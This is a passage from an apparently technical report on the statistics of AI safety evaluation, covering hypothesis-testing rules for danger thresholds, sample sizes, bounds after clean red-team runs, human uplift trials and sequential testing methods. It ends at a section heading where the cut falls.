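A decision rule also influences which models reach the test. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, analyse this as a game. The regulator announces a rule. An applicant who knows more about the product than the regulator does then decides whether to pay for a trial, and earns a reward if the product is approved. An applicant who cares only about expected profit will submit even a product that is certain not to work if

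probability of false approval > cost of the trial / reward for approval

Suppose testing costs a developer $1 million, and clearance is worth $10 million because the model can go on sale without safeguards. The developer knows that the model's true rate is exactly 50%. If the regulator requires proof of safety, the 5% chance of clearance is worth about $0.5 million, so it is cheaper to skip the test and add the safeguards. The chance is worth $4.8 million if the regulator goes by the score alone, and $9.5 million if it requires proof of danger, so in both cases the developer takes the test. If clearance is worth $100 million, even a 5% chance is worth $5 million, more than the test costs. To deter the developer, the regulator would then have to bring the risk of false clearance below 1%, which means clearing only scores of 44% or less.

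In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a trial costs 10 and approval pays 25. For a tenth of the potential applicants, the chance that their product is ineffective is 30%, and for the rest it is 80%. If the regulator's limit on the false approval rate is below about 16%, nobody applies. Between 16% and 32%, only the stronger group applies. Just above 32%, the others apply too, and the share of approved products that don't work jumps from about one in six to well over half. Relaxing the rule slightly can therefore do much more damage than its error rate suggests, because it changes who applies.

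The model also connects to the costs of each mistake. Shi and colleagues look for the rule that does best in the worst case, and find that the regulator must keep the share of ineffective products among those approved at or below

benefit of a good approval / (benefit of a good approval + harm of a bad one)

This has the same form as the Bayesian cost rule. If a bad approval does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, at most 1 approval in 101 may be bad. But the criterion does not penalize refusing a good product, so even a rule strict enough to deter every applicant satisfies it. A regulator who wants to avoid needless restriction needs an additional condition.

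The results only partly apply to AI. In the game, the applicant can't influence the evidence, but AI developers often choose the prompts and tools. Drug companies also pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a trial, which discourages weak applications. AI tests usually cost very little compared with the value of a major release, so their cost deters hardly anyone. A regulator could penalize failure more heavily, for example with a waiting period before a new application, but that would also hurt developers of safe models who fail by chance.

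### A proposal to separate the value judgement from the test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system has to work, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. Then a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the limit. The procedure therefore requires evidence of safety, because an uncertain result has a high upper bound and fails.

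The division of labour is sound, because how much failure society should accept is not an engineering question, and fixing the answer in public stops a developer from adjusting it to fit a result. But the authority fixes only those two things in the first stage, and it should also fix the confidence level. A bound is easier to meet at 90% confidence than at 99%, so the level determines how much doubt counts against the developer.

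The second stage is weaker. Its basic tool, RoMA, generates many slightly altered versions of one input and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each version. It then checks whether these values follow a bell curve, transforming them mathematically if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set level. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution.

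RoMA uses the bell curve to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the estimate depends on the curve being accurate far out in its tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values often fail the check when someone adds random typing errors to a language model's input, which voids the formal guarantee. They report that RoMA was still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer in one such case. That is impressive for a system that fails about 6% of the time, but it is little evidence that RoMA would be accurate enough for limits of one in a million.

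Similar assumptions cause trouble in established industries. In *Phasing out Monte Carlo*, Osan (2026) counts 23 regulated frameworks, for products from medicines to road surfaces, that accept or reject a batch by a fixed rule based on the average and spread of a small sample. In three worked examples with moderately lopsided or heavy-tailed data, assuming a bell curve raised or lowered the calculated chance of acceptance by as much as 10 to 13 percentage points.

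If the values don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until they do, or testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible. Narrowing the conditions conflicts with the first stage, where the authority was supposed to fix them in advance. The certificate would list the excluded conditions, such as inputs with typing errors, but users would still make those errors.

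Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, borrowed from aviation. They describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate. For 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, or some 73,000 years of testing at a million inputs per second. The units also don't match. The limit is per hour of driving, but the test measures failures per altered image, and a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour.

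For language models, a regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with an exact confidence interval on independently drawn test items. This would not require assuming a bell curve or having access to the system's confidence values. It could support failure limits of a few per cent, but not one in a billion.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* shows how easily uncertainty can be ignored when nobody specifies how to account for it. In its illustration of statistical reasoning, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. The illustration includes no interval, although the same paper recommends confidence bounds for such estimates. If the score were a failure rate from 50 tests, its exact 95% interval would run from about 9% to 31%, and the system would not have been shown to meet the limit.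 With 500 tests, the interval would be about 15% to 22%, which would be enough to show that it did. Another of the paper's templates requires a risk rate at or below the threshold "within statistical confidence interval". A developer could take that to mean that the whole interval must lie below the threshold, or that only part of it must. The first reading requires evidence that the system meets the limit, while the second passes any system that has not been shown to exceed it.

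## How much testing does a pass or a fail require?

A decision rule determines whether a model passes or fails when its score is too close to the threshold to be conclusive, and a larger test makes such results less common. With a threshold of 50%, an evaluator needs about 150 independent items for a good chance of passing a model whose true rate is 10 points lower, and more than 15,000 if it is only 1 point lower. Behaviour that should almost never happen needs a different calculation, because the test may record no cases of it. To rule out a rate of 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 trials in which the behaviour never occurs.

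### Power analysis

In a *power analysis*, the evaluator works out before testing how many items she needs. She chooses the smallest difference that matters, the risk she accepts of declaring a difference that isn't there (usually 5%), and the power she wants, meaning the chance of detecting that difference if it exists (usually 80%). For two models that answer the same items, Miller gives the formula

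n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference that matters, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average variance between attempts at the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per item. The evaluator estimates the variances from earlier results.

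In Miller's example, the models' scores on an item never vary between attempts, ω² is 1/9 and the difference to detect is 3 points. The formula gives 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. (His 1/9 repeats the slip about paired differences mentioned earlier. The correct figure is 1/12, which gives about 727 items.)

If the benchmark already exists, the evaluator can fix the sample size n and solve for δ, the *minimum detectable effect*. She then knows, before spending any money, whether the test could detect an effect of the size she cares about.

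### One model against a fixed threshold

A threshold decision involves only one model, so the second model's variance drops out. If the evaluator requires proof of safety, she also limits only the risk of false clearance, and z₁ falls to 1.645. For items marked right or wrong and run once each, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 × √( t(1 − t) ) + 0.842 × √( p(1 − p) ))² / (t − p)²

where t is the threshold and p is the true rate of a model that ought to pass. For a threshold of 50% and a true rate of 45%, this is (0.822 + 0.419)² / 0.05², or 617 items. The next table gives the approximate number for other distances. The risk of false clearance at the threshold is 5% throughout.

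| True rate | Distance from the 50% threshold | Items for an 80% chance of clearance | Items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | 153 | 266 |
| 45% | 5 points | 617 | 1,077 |
| 48% | 2 points | 3,860 | 6,760 |
| 49% | 1 point | 15,450 | 27,050 |

Because the threshold is 50%, the same numbers apply when the rule requires proof of danger and the model is the same distance above the threshold. The numbers are valid only if the items are independent. With five questions per text and a correlation of 0.1 within each text, every figure in the table rises by 40%, so the 617 items become about 860.

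The cost of testing grows with the inverse square of the model's distance from the threshold. Halving the distance means the standard error must also be halved, which takes four times as many items. If each item costs $100 to run, clearing a model 10 points below the threshold would cost about $15,000. The cost would rise to about $1.5 million for a model 1 point below the threshold and roughly $6 million for a model half a point below it.

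For a model exactly on the threshold, the formula divides by zero, and the proof-of-safety rule clears the model 5% of the time however many items the test has. No feasible test can settle such a case, so a framework shouldn't require one. It can instead specify both the threshold and a lower rate at which a model should usually pass. If a framework set these at 50% and 45%, with a 5% risk of false clearance and an 80% chance of a correct pass, the test would need 617 items. A model at 48% would still fail that test most of the time, and its developer could then decide whether to run a larger test or add the safeguards.

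Tests of 100 items are far too small to detect distances like these. The smallest detectable distance from a 50% threshold is about 12 percentage points with 100 items and about 4 with 1,000.

Comparing two models takes more testing than comparing one model with a fixed threshold, because both scores vary. If the models answer different items, distinguishing a score of 40% from one of 50% takes about 300 items per model, compared with 153 for a fixed threshold. The same problem arises in robotics: in simulations for *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on robot control programs, every statistical procedure had low power to detect gaps of about 10 points or less when each comparison was limited to 100 trials. In the hardest cases, no procedure detected the gap even half the time.

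### What a clean result rules out

Some thresholds concern behaviour that should be very rare, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. A good model may produce no harmful answers in testing, and the evaluator has to judge how strongly that result shows that the behaviour is rare enough.

If a model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

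upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no bad behavior in n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of bad behavior is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10 trials, the bound is 25.9%. A model that behaves badly a quarter of the time would pass all 10 trials about 6% of the time. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials | Upper bound after no events | Upper bound after one event |
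|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

These bounds are one-sided. The interval of 0 to 36.9% quoted earlier for a model with 8 clean runs is two-sided, so it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The one-sided upper bound for the same runs would be 31%.

The 299 trials are a minimum, and a test of that size fails many acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an event. A model at 0.1% would still fail about one time in four. To give the 0.5% model an 80% chance of passing, while keeping the risk of passing a model at 1% to 5%, the evaluator needs nearly 2,000 trials and can allow about a dozen events. She has to choose the larger test at the start. If she plans 299 trials, sees one event and keeps testing until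 the upper bound falls below 1%, the risk of passing a model at 1% is no longer held to 5% unless her rule allowed for the extension.

### Trials that are not independent

Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if the trials are independent. Trials in *red-teaming*, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, often aren't independent, because prompt writers commonly paraphrase a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a prompt will probably refuse the others.

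Suppose a test has 300 prompts in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such data, which lets the harm rate differ between families. Under that model, a test with no harmful responses rules out only harm rates above about 2%, twice the bound for independent prompts. If every prompt in a family always got the same response, the test would amount to 12 trials and the bound would be 22%.

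A skilled attacker's attempts depend on each other even more strongly. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting each prompt as a trial would lower the upper bound from 95% to 3% without any new evidence.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described 328 prompts, of which four produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for release, because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published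 figures. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found exact counts of both harmful results and trials for only one measure, and no information about dependence for any.

### Comparing two models and bounding one

Developers often report that a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur calculated how likely each of eight safety test suites would be to detect an improvement if the old model gave harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. This probability, called statistical power, ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

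The same suites do much better at setting an upper bound for a single model. The table shows both for four of them.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

A developer could use AdvBench to show that a model's harm rate on such prompts is below 1%, but would usually fail to detect that one model's rate is half another's. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to show a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

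The power figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they don't show which suites are better. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless questions that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also treats the two models' results as independent samples. If both models answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 1,940 prompts would be enough, which is still more than AdvBench has.

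Kaur weighs a clean result by how much more likely it is under a lower harm rate than under a higher one. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times more likely if the rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. The regulator described earlier, who considers a dangerous release 100 times worse than a needless delay, needs a factor of 100. If the lower rate is again half the higher one, she needs 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

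Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single harmful answer, by 1.4 times in the 1% case. But in that case both results favour the lower rate. A rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

For very rare harms, a better procedure helps more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence if dangerous models produced the harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. Evaluators therefore have to try the procedure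 on a model known to have the dangerous capability and on one known to be acceptable. Developers often build models known to have the capability, but Kaur writes that they almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds against them. The success rate against acceptable models would be particularly hard to estimate.

### When can a developer say that a capability is absent?

A single success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures rules out every possible success. A developer that wants to say the model can't do it therefore has to specify a success rate that the model falls below. In the 2026 workshop paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test equivalent to the proof-of-safety rule, with the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at or above a chosen threshold. They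 derive exact tests and power curves for small samples, a version that can stop early and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once.

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10% and the model fails all of 20 attempts. A model at the threshold would do that 12% of the time, so the result doesn't reject, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the model's true rate is at least 10%. Twenty attempts are too few to reject it, since no result could be stronger evidence of a low rate than zero successes. With 29 attempts, zero successes is enough to reject it, but a model with a true rate of 2% would fail every attempt only 56% of the time. With 61 attempts, the evaluator can allow up to two successes, and the same model would pass 88% of the time.

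Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. How serious this is depends on which threshold a reader takes a claim to imply. For example, 20 failures in 20 attempts are good evidence against a success rate above 14% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%. A reader who is told only that "the model could not complete the task" has to guess which threshold was meant.

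*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, mainly because capabilities are broad and depend on context. Testing a larger sample of the same kind of items would not solve this problem.

### Trials with people

Many of the company thresholds described earlier concern how much a model helps a person, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The direct way to measure this *uplift* is a randomised trial in which some people get the model and others don't. Testing people costs far more than running prompts, so these trials are small.

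Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, while the other half could use only the internet. The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

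Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with models cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Far fewer people finished, so the actual power was much lower. At the internet group's success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (roughly from 6.6% to 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling. They describe the trial as underpowered, but they write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is a stronger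 claim than the main result can support.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The pooled estimate is more informative than nine successes, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies partly on results from easier tasks to estimate the effect on the hard ones.

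If a framework required safeguards at a threefold uplift, the pooled interval would support clearing these models. At a twofold threshold, the result is inconclusive, and a developer who reported "no significant uplift" would be treating it as a pass. The trial ended in August 2025, so it also can't clear newer models.

A trial large enough to determine whether uplift reaches twofold is possible but expensive. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeds, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 250 people per group. Showing that uplift is less than twofold, when there is none, would take nearly 400. Detecting a rise to 1.42 times that rate would take about 1,200.

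### Planning a trial that can show no effect

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, several of which address this problem. Before they start, researchers should choose one primary outcome and record both the minimum detectable effect and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They should first pilot the full procedure on people outside the trial and check for floor effects, where a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds. Hong and colleagues ran pilots and consulted experts but still expected nearly three times as many successes in the internet group as they got. They suggest larger pilots or a longer trial.

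The guidelines also warn against reading a large *p-value* (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true) as evidence of no effect. They suggest that researchers who expect little or no effect use *equivalence testing*, in which the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin. For a danger threshold, the margin would be the uplift at which safeguards become necessary. The test would only need to rule out uplift at or above that margin, so it would be one-sided, like the non-inferiority test suggested earlier for "similarly safe" models.

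The guidelines recommend planning for a significance level of 0.005 or lower, instead of 0.05, to prevent false discoveries in a young field, but this standard suits danger thresholds badly. In the trial above, a two-sided test at that level would raise the number of people needed to detect a doubling from about 250 per group to 540. In a trial of fixed size, the stricter level makes it harder to establish that a model helps, so counting "not significant" as a pass would let through more models that are dangerous. The stricter level makes sense when a developer claims that its model is safe and the null hypothesis is that it is dangerous. The guidelines are a proposal, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

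## Can testing stop as soon as the answer is clear?

Testing can stop early if the evaluator chooses a rule beforehand that allows for repeated looks at the results. A model far from the threshold may then need only a few dozen attempts, although one close to it can need more than an ordinary test would. Applying an ordinary test after every batch and stopping when the result is favourable can make wrong verdicts several times more common than the stated error rate.

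### Why an ordinary test allows only one look

Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 50%, the danger threshold, and the evaluator has 1,000 items. If she requires proof of safety and checks for significance only once, after all the items, she wrongly clears the model 5% of the time. If she checks after every 100 items and stops as soon as the score is significantly below 50%, she wrongly clears it about one time in six. Each check is another chance for the score to be low by luck, and stopping then prevents the remaining items from correcting it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking without limit is certain to get a false result eventually.

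Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect of repeated checks on leaderboards, which rank models by their average scores. They simulated six models answering 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. The models were equally accurate, so any claim that one was better than another was false. With a nominal error rate of 5%, one standard method made at least one false claim in 30% of runs and another in 51%. Their own sequential method did so in 1.6%. When they checked only once, at a planned point, the two standard methods made false claims in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the higher error rates.

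Exact ties are the hardest case. When the simulated models differed by steps of 0.4 percentage points, the standard methods erred in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs. But a model exactly at a danger threshold is like a tie, and a limit on false clearances is meant to cover that case.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, found much the same when comparing two equally good systems. Hait checked an ordinary 95% interval for the difference after each batch and stopped once it lay above zero. This procedure produced a false win for the first system in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations. A single planned check would produce one 2.5% of the time.

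Stopping early is harmless if the scores don't affect when it happens. An evaluator whose budget is cut halfway through can still use an ordinary confidence interval, but one who stops because the score has just dropped below the threshold can't.

### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets an evaluator check the results after every attempt. She picks two success rates to tell apart and the risk of error she accepts at each. Suppose that, under some framework, a 15% success rate on a class of dangerous tasks is unacceptable and a model at 5% should pass, with a 5% risk of the wrong verdict in each case. She keeps a running total that starts at zero.

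1. After each success, she adds ln(0.15 / 0.05) = ln 3, or about 1.10, because a success is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%.
2. After each failure, she adds ln(0.85 / 0.95), or about −0.11, because a failure is slightly less likely at 15%.
3. If the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, she stops and requires safeguards. If it falls to −2.94, she stops and clears the model. Otherwise she continues.

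Three successes in a row are enough to require safeguards, and 27 failures in a row are enough to clear the model. Each success cancels out about ten failures, so a model that succeeds once needs 38 attempts to be cleared. A fixed plan with the same error limits always takes 93 attempts and clears the model if no more than 8 succeed.

*AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts the test to AI agents, gives the boundaries as ln((1 − β) / α) and ln(β / (1 − α)), where α is the accepted risk of failing a good agent and β is the accepted risk of passing a bad one. In its example, a good agent succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 80%, with α set to 5% and β to 10%. An agent then passes after 20 straight successes and fails after 5 straight failures. These settings allow a higher risk of passing a bad agent than of failing a good one, so a regulator who worries more about unreliable agents should swap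 the two values.

The table shows how the test of 5% against 15% performs for models with different true rates. The first two columns of results assume that testing can go on indefinitely.

| True rate | Average number of attempts | Chance that the model needs safeguards | Still undecided after 93 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 55 | 3% | 10% |
| 9.2% | 80 | 48% | 30% |
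| 15% | 43 | 95% | 8% |
| 25% | 18 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

At 5%, the test needs about 40% fewer attempts than the fixed plan, similar to the reduction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average when the true rate is either of the two chosen rates. The reduction is similar in the earlier example, which needed 617 items to tell a rate of 45% from one of 50%. Wald's test would need about 380 on average for a model at 45%.

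The test performs worst when the true rate is between the two chosen rates. At 9.2%, gains and losses cancel out on average, so the total doesn't tend to rise or fall. Three tests in ten run longer than the fixed plan, about 6% are still going after 200 attempts, and the two verdicts are nearly equally likely. That may be acceptable, since choosing 5% and 15% implies that either verdict is tolerable for rates in between. But "cleared" then doesn't mean that the model's rate is below 5%, and a developer shouldn't report it that way. If a rate of 9% is already too dangerous, the framework has to set the upper rate there, which requires a longer test.

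### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Newer methods don't require the evaluator to name a second rate. They are easiest to understand as gambling. Imagine a bettor who believes that a model's true rate is below the threshold t. She starts with one unit of money and, before each attempt, bets that the model will fail, at odds that would be fair if its true rate were exactly t. After the attempt,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (t − x))

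where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The size of the bet is λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 / (1 − t). She may change it between attempts but has to choose it before seeing the next result.

If the true rate is t or higher, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so she can't expect to make money however she bets. *Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit on the risk of error:

probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

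For a 5% risk, 1/α is 20, so the evaluator can check the bettor's wealth after every attempt and clear the model once that wealth reaches 20. A model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared, because the inequality covers all the checks together.

With a threshold of 15% and λ = 0.784, the bettor's wealth grows by about 12% after each failure and drops to a third after each success. It exceeds 20 after 27 straight failures, as in Wald's test, because the multipliers are the same probability ratios. Unlike Wald's test, the betting test lets her bet differently without losing the guarantee, and a badly chosen bet only makes the test slower. Khosravi and Huo avoid depending on one choice by averaging the wealth of five gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50% of their money on each item.

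Statisticians call a measure of evidence like this an *e-value*. It can't be negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a series of such values that keeps this property no matter when the evaluator decides to stop.

The same idea gives a range for the true rate. The evaluator sets up a separate game against every candidate rate, with bets in both directions, and discards a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 20. The remaining candidates form a *confidence sequence*, a range that she updates after every attempt. In at least 95% of repeated studies, the range contains the true rate at every look, whereas an ordinary interval has this guarantee for only one look. An evaluator who plans 299 trials and sees one harmful answer could keep testing, provided that she had used the sequence from the start.

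### The price is a wider interval

Hait gives a simple formula for the width of one kind of confidence sequence. Adapted to items marked right or wrong, the distance from the score to either end of the range after n items is

√( (n + ρ) × ln( (n + ρ) / (ρ × α²) ) ) / (2n)

where ρ is a constant, chosen in advance, that determines at what test size the range is relatively narrowest. The table uses α = 5% and ρ = 200, as Hait does in one simulation, and compares the result with an ordinary 95% interval around a score of 50%.

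| Items | Ordinary interval, one look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | ± 21.9 points |
| 400 | ± 4.9 points | ± 8.2 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | ± 4.8 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 points | ± 1.6 points |

A confidence sequence needs about 2,400 items to become as narrow as an ordinary confidence interval on 1,000. Whether it is worth using depends on how far the model's true rate is from the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the whole sequence would typically be below the threshold after about 110 items for a model whose true rate is 30%, and after about 940 for one at 45%. Wald's test needs far fewer items for the second model because the evaluator specifies in advance which two rates to distinguish.

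This formula requires more evaluations than necessary when failures are rare, because it assumes nothing about the results except their possible range. Sequences that adapt to how much the results vary can require fewer. In one of Hait's simulated comparisons, switching to such a sequence reduced the median length of the best design from 7,980 paired evaluations to 4,520. An evaluator who needs to check the results only a few times can also schedule those checks and use a stricter cut-off at each, as clinical trials do.

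Stopping early also makes a test harder to reproduce. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that the stopping point depends on the results, so two runs of the same test can end at different lengths. A regulator who wants to check a verdict therefore needs all the results in the order they arrived.

The package described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead ends a test once the interval is narrow enough. This rule suits a researcher who wants to describe a model's performance, but it can leave a pass–fail decision unresolved. If the threshold is 50%, for example, an interval from 48% to 52% is narrow but doesn't show whether the model passes. The rule also needs care when failures are rare, because a chance run without failures narrows the interval sooner, and the test may then end when the observed failure rate is below the true rate.

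### How much early stopping saves

Early stopping saves the most testing when many of the models are easy to judge. Khosravi and Huo replayed the results of 395 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked which models were in the top three. Most clearly were not, so their testing could end early, and deciding for all 395 took 6.2% of the full evaluation. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also concludes that the savings depend on difficulty. A regulator screening many models, most of them well below a danger threshold, could expect large savings overall but not on the close cases.

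The number of separate guarantees can matter even more. Hait used MMLU results to estimate how many questions a sequential test would need to show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct when the real gap was about 10 points. Each step gave both models the same question. A *pooled* design, which drew questions from the intended mix of subjects and kept one confidence sequence for the overall difference, finished after a median of 305 questions. A *stratified* design, which kept a separate sequence for each of the 57 subjects and combined them, needed between about 24,000 and 30,400 questions, depending on the mix.

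The gap is so large because the stratified design divides the 5% risk among 57 sequences and then adds up their uncertainty. Hait says that this baseline is deliberately conservative and that sharper methods exist for an overall verdict, so the hundredfold difference is not a general estimate of what pooling saves. If a safety framework sets one threshold for hacking tasks as a whole, the pooled design is enough. If the model must be below the threshold in every kind of hacking, the framework needs evidence on each kind, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one kind is high.

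An evaluator can also try to use fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tested this on simulated models answering 500 questions. They used earlier models' results to predict how a new model would do on each question, and measured how many questions it took to narrow the new model's confidence sequence to a set width. No method of choosing questions was best throughout, and random choice was often competitive. Choosing questions by these predictions helped less when the new model differed from the earlier ones, which is likely for the advanced models that regulators care about most. The paper is preliminary, and Hsu and Shekhar acknowledge that the simplified procedure they ran does not always carry the full guarantee. In a legal test, random choice also protects the evaluator from the accusation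 of picking questions to suit a verdict.

### Audits that go looking for failures

Choosing cases adaptively makes more sense when the aim is to find a weakness. Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who uses each result to choose the next case. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs, making up at least 5% of all inputs, on which the system scores below a required level. The auditor tracks two kinds of evidence, each measured as a bettor's wealth. One grows as she finds evidence of a failure mode, and the other grows as her search keeps failing to find one. The system fails the audit if the first reaches 20 and passes if the second does. If neither reaches 20 before the cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

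An auditor can fail a system at any time, but can pass it only after using up a search budget set in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before then, no valid test can usefully reject the claim "this auditor will find a failure." The budget therefore determines how demanding the audit is.

The method was tried on a language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, so a test of the average score would have passed it. But agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor wasn't told the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones, and the best version of the test was the most likely to report a failure mode.

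Zhou and colleagues report that some audits need only about 20 cases. In their simulations with hard science questions, the auditor that needed 15 to 25 cases already knew where the failure was, so that range is closer to a best case than to a planning figure. More worryingly, weak auditors that followed a search plan fixed in advance often passed systems that did have a failure mode. The verdict was correct only in the sense that this search had found nothing, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system was robust. An audit of this kind also can't estimate an average success rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for unusual cases.

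### What a regulator must fix beforehand

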